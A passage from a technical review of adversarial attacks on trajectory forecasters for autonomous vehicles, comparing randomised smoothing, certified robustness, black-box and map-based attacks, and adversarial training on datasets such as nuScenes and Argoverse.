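| | Positions, in use only | 0.34 m | 1.41 m | 2.71 m |
| | Controls, in training and use | 0.38 m | 0.49 m | 1.10 m |
| Trajectron++, left turns | None | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 2.06 m |
| | Positions, in use only | 0.47 m | 0.64 m | 2.02 m |
| ADAPT, roundabouts | None | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.75 m |
| | Controls, in use only | 0.49 m | 0.54 m | 0.57 m |
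| ADAPT, left turns | None | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.95 m |
| | Controls, in use only | 1.16 m | 1.51 m | 1.43 m |

Smoothing produced a large gain for Trajectron++ at roundabouts but almost none in the simulated left turns. For ADAPT, the best setting lowered the error under attack in both kinds of traffic without reducing clean accuracy.

The wrong noise setting can increase a forecaster's error. Noise on the positions raised ADAPT's clean error at roundabouts from 0.54 to 1.50 m. For Trajectron++ at roundabouts, control noise equivalent to 1 m, added only during use, raised the error under the strongest attack from 6.34 to 10.09 m. Because Schumann and colleagues compared the settings by their test results, someone choosing one in advance could expect less benefit.

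It is also unclear how strong the attack was. Smoothed ADAPT had a lower error on left turns under the 1 m attack than under the 0.25 m attack, so the search must have missed stronger attacks. Schumann and colleagues don't say whether the attack accounted for the smoothing. If it used the original forecaster's gradients, it was effectively a transfer attack. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many noisy copies, as Athalye and colleagues did when they broke image defences that relied on randomness.

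### What a certificate covers

Bahari and colleagues used the median of 100 noisy forecasts to certify pedestrian forecasts against every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.1 m. This limit applies to the whole past path, so an attacker who shifts all nine positions equally can move each by only 3.3 cm.

The smoothed version of EqMotion, a recent forecaster, had an FDE of 1.14 m, compared with 1.12 m for the original. Its certified FDE, the largest error that the guarantee allows, was 2.07 m. In 57% of cases, another pedestrian was inside the region where the forecast could end up, although the forecast itself came that close to someone in only 10.6%. The guaranteed performance is therefore much worse than the usual performance. When all pedestrians in the scene could move adversarially, instead of just one, the average distance from the final forecast to the edge of its certified region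 grew from 0.99 to 1.21 m.

Filtering out some of the noise before the forecast tightened the guarantee, reducing that distance from 1.20 to 0.78 m at the same FDE of 1.2 m. The smoothed forecaster also ran in under a tenth of a second on one graphics card, so using the 100 copies may still be practical on the road.

TrajRS, the 2026 method of Zhang and colleagues, estimates how often a forecast stays within the chosen safety threshold when the input is noisy, and calculates a certified radius

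R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is a cautious lower estimate of the share of noisy inputs that produce a safe forecast. The value Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of the area lies. If σ is 0.4 m and p is 99%, R is 0.4 × 2.33, or 0.93 m. If p is 50%, R is zero.

The number of noisy samples also limits the radius R. Even if all 10,000 samples in the main test are safe, the lower estimate of p is about 99.93%, so R can't exceed 3.2σ.

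This guarantee leaves out a lot:

- It applies to the smoothed forecaster, and the tests covered only pedestrians.
- R limits the combined shift in everyone's past positions. If four people each have eight recorded positions, a radius of 0.93 m allows an equal shift of only 16 cm per position.
- It guarantees that at least half of the noisy inputs still give a safe result after the attack. The others may not.
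- The main version counts only the best of 20 predicted paths, and a planner can't know which one that is.
- The calculation needs the true future path, so it can assess a forecaster on recorded data but can't certify a new forecast on the road.

Under the main test's 2 m threshold, a forecast that someone will stand still for 4.8 seconds counts as safe if that person actually walks at less than about 0.77 m/s.

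Zhang and colleagues also certified all of a model's predictions together, which is more useful to a planner, but report this only for selected examples. In one scene, smoothed Trajectron++ had a certified radius of 0.73 m at the 2 m threshold. AgentFormer had no certified radius at 2 m and 0.25 m at 3 m, because its predicted paths spread more widely.

### Black-box attacks

A driver is unlikely to know the parameters of another car's forecaster, so *DTP-Attack* needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether a path has caused a large enough error. It starts from a path that causes such an error, however different from the original, and repeatedly moves it closer to the original while the answer stays yes. With 1,000 tries per scene, it made 76% to 81% of vehicles appear to leave their lane when the forecaster had no map, and 41% when the forecaster was Trajectron++ with a map.

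The attack also multiplied ADE by 1.9 to 4.2. These factors depend partly on the attacker's target, since the search looks for the smallest change that pushes the error past a set threshold, 7.5 m on nuScenes and 3.5 m on Apolloscape. The yes-or-no answer is hard to get because it requires comparing the forecast with the car's true future path, and another driver can see neither in advance. In practice, an attacker would probably prepare the path on a similar forecaster.

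Attacks made against one forecaster can also work on another. Cao and colleagues found that AdvDO paths kept at least 77% of their effect when transferred between versions of the same forecaster with and without a map. The paths also had some effect when transferred between AgentFormer and Trajectron++.

None of these tests included an adversarially trained forecaster, so they show that attacks are a danger but not whether adversarial training reduces it. Training on more varied data may offer some protection. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues found that attacks damaged three forecasters less when they were trained on the large Argoverse 2 dataset instead of data from German roundabouts, even though the Argoverse 2 versions were the least accurate without an attack.

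### Attacks on the map

A map usually makes attacks on the past path less effective. When Zhang and colleagues gave Trajectron++ a map, its ADE fell by 22% on normal paths and by 31% on attacked ones. They suggest the map makes the forecaster rely less on the positions the attacker controls.

But it also gives attackers a second target. Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, assumed that someone had gained access to the server from which a car downloads its maps. Two of their four forecasters read the map as an image, and PGD could change each pixel by 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale. The other two, PGP and LaPred, read it as a list of points along the lanes, and the attack could move each coordinate by up to 1 m. The table gives the best-of-10 ADE on nuScenes:

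| Forecaster | No attack | White-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 m | 4.43 m | 2.71 m |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 m | 2.59 m | 1.70 m |
| PGP | 0.94 m | 1.61 m | 1.26 m |
| LaPred | 1.22 m | 1.73 m | 1.41 m |

The vehicles' past paths were unchanged, so defences that smooth or check those paths would find nothing unusual.

Zheng and colleagues defended the map with filters instead of adversarial training. For maps stored as images, a filter that removes details smaller than 3 by 3 pixels cut AgentFormer's ADE under attack from 3.72 to 2.23 m in a ten-scene test, almost exactly its error without an attack. For maps stored as lane points, smoothing each lane cut PGP's ADE under attack from 1.35 to 1.12 m, still well above its error of 0.80 m without an attack. Zheng and colleagues did not report an attack designed to get past the image filter, and an attacker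 who knew about it could add marks larger than 3 by 3 pixels.

### Comparisons still missing

The closest comparison of adversarial training with smoothing comes from Jiao and colleagues, who also tested Zhang's method of averaging each position with its neighbours. This involves no random noise. The table gives ADE when the forecaster smooths paths only in use:

| Dataset | Smoothing, ADE attack | Standard adversarial training, ADE attack | Smoothing, no attack | Standard adversarial training, no attack |
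|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 1 | 4.32 m | 3.79 m | 1.68 m | 1.67 m |
| Argoverse 2 | 3.51 m | 3.67 m | 1.23 m | 1.06 m |
| Apolloscape | 3.49 m | 3.68 m | 2.07 m | 1.87 m |

Smoothing gave slightly more protection than standard adversarial training on two of the three datasets, but its clean error was higher. SSAT beat smoothing under attack on all three. Jiao and colleagues don't say whether the attacker took the smoothing into account, so smoothing may be less protective than these figures suggest.

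No one appears to have compared SSAT with RobustTraj or with randomised smoothing on the same forecaster and data. The published numbers aren't directly comparable because SSAT's main results are for LaneGCN on three-second forecasts, RobustTraj's are for AgentFormer on six-second forecasts, and the smoothing study used other forecasters and an attack with a constrained future path.

A fair test would run the same drivable attacks against every defence at several budgets, including some larger than those used in training. The attacker would compute gradients through the complete defence, averaging over any random noise, and would also try a gradient-free search. Attacks on the map would need a separate test. Mohan and colleagues (2026) evaluated only undefended networks, and they list robust training and its behaviour in real vehicles as future work.
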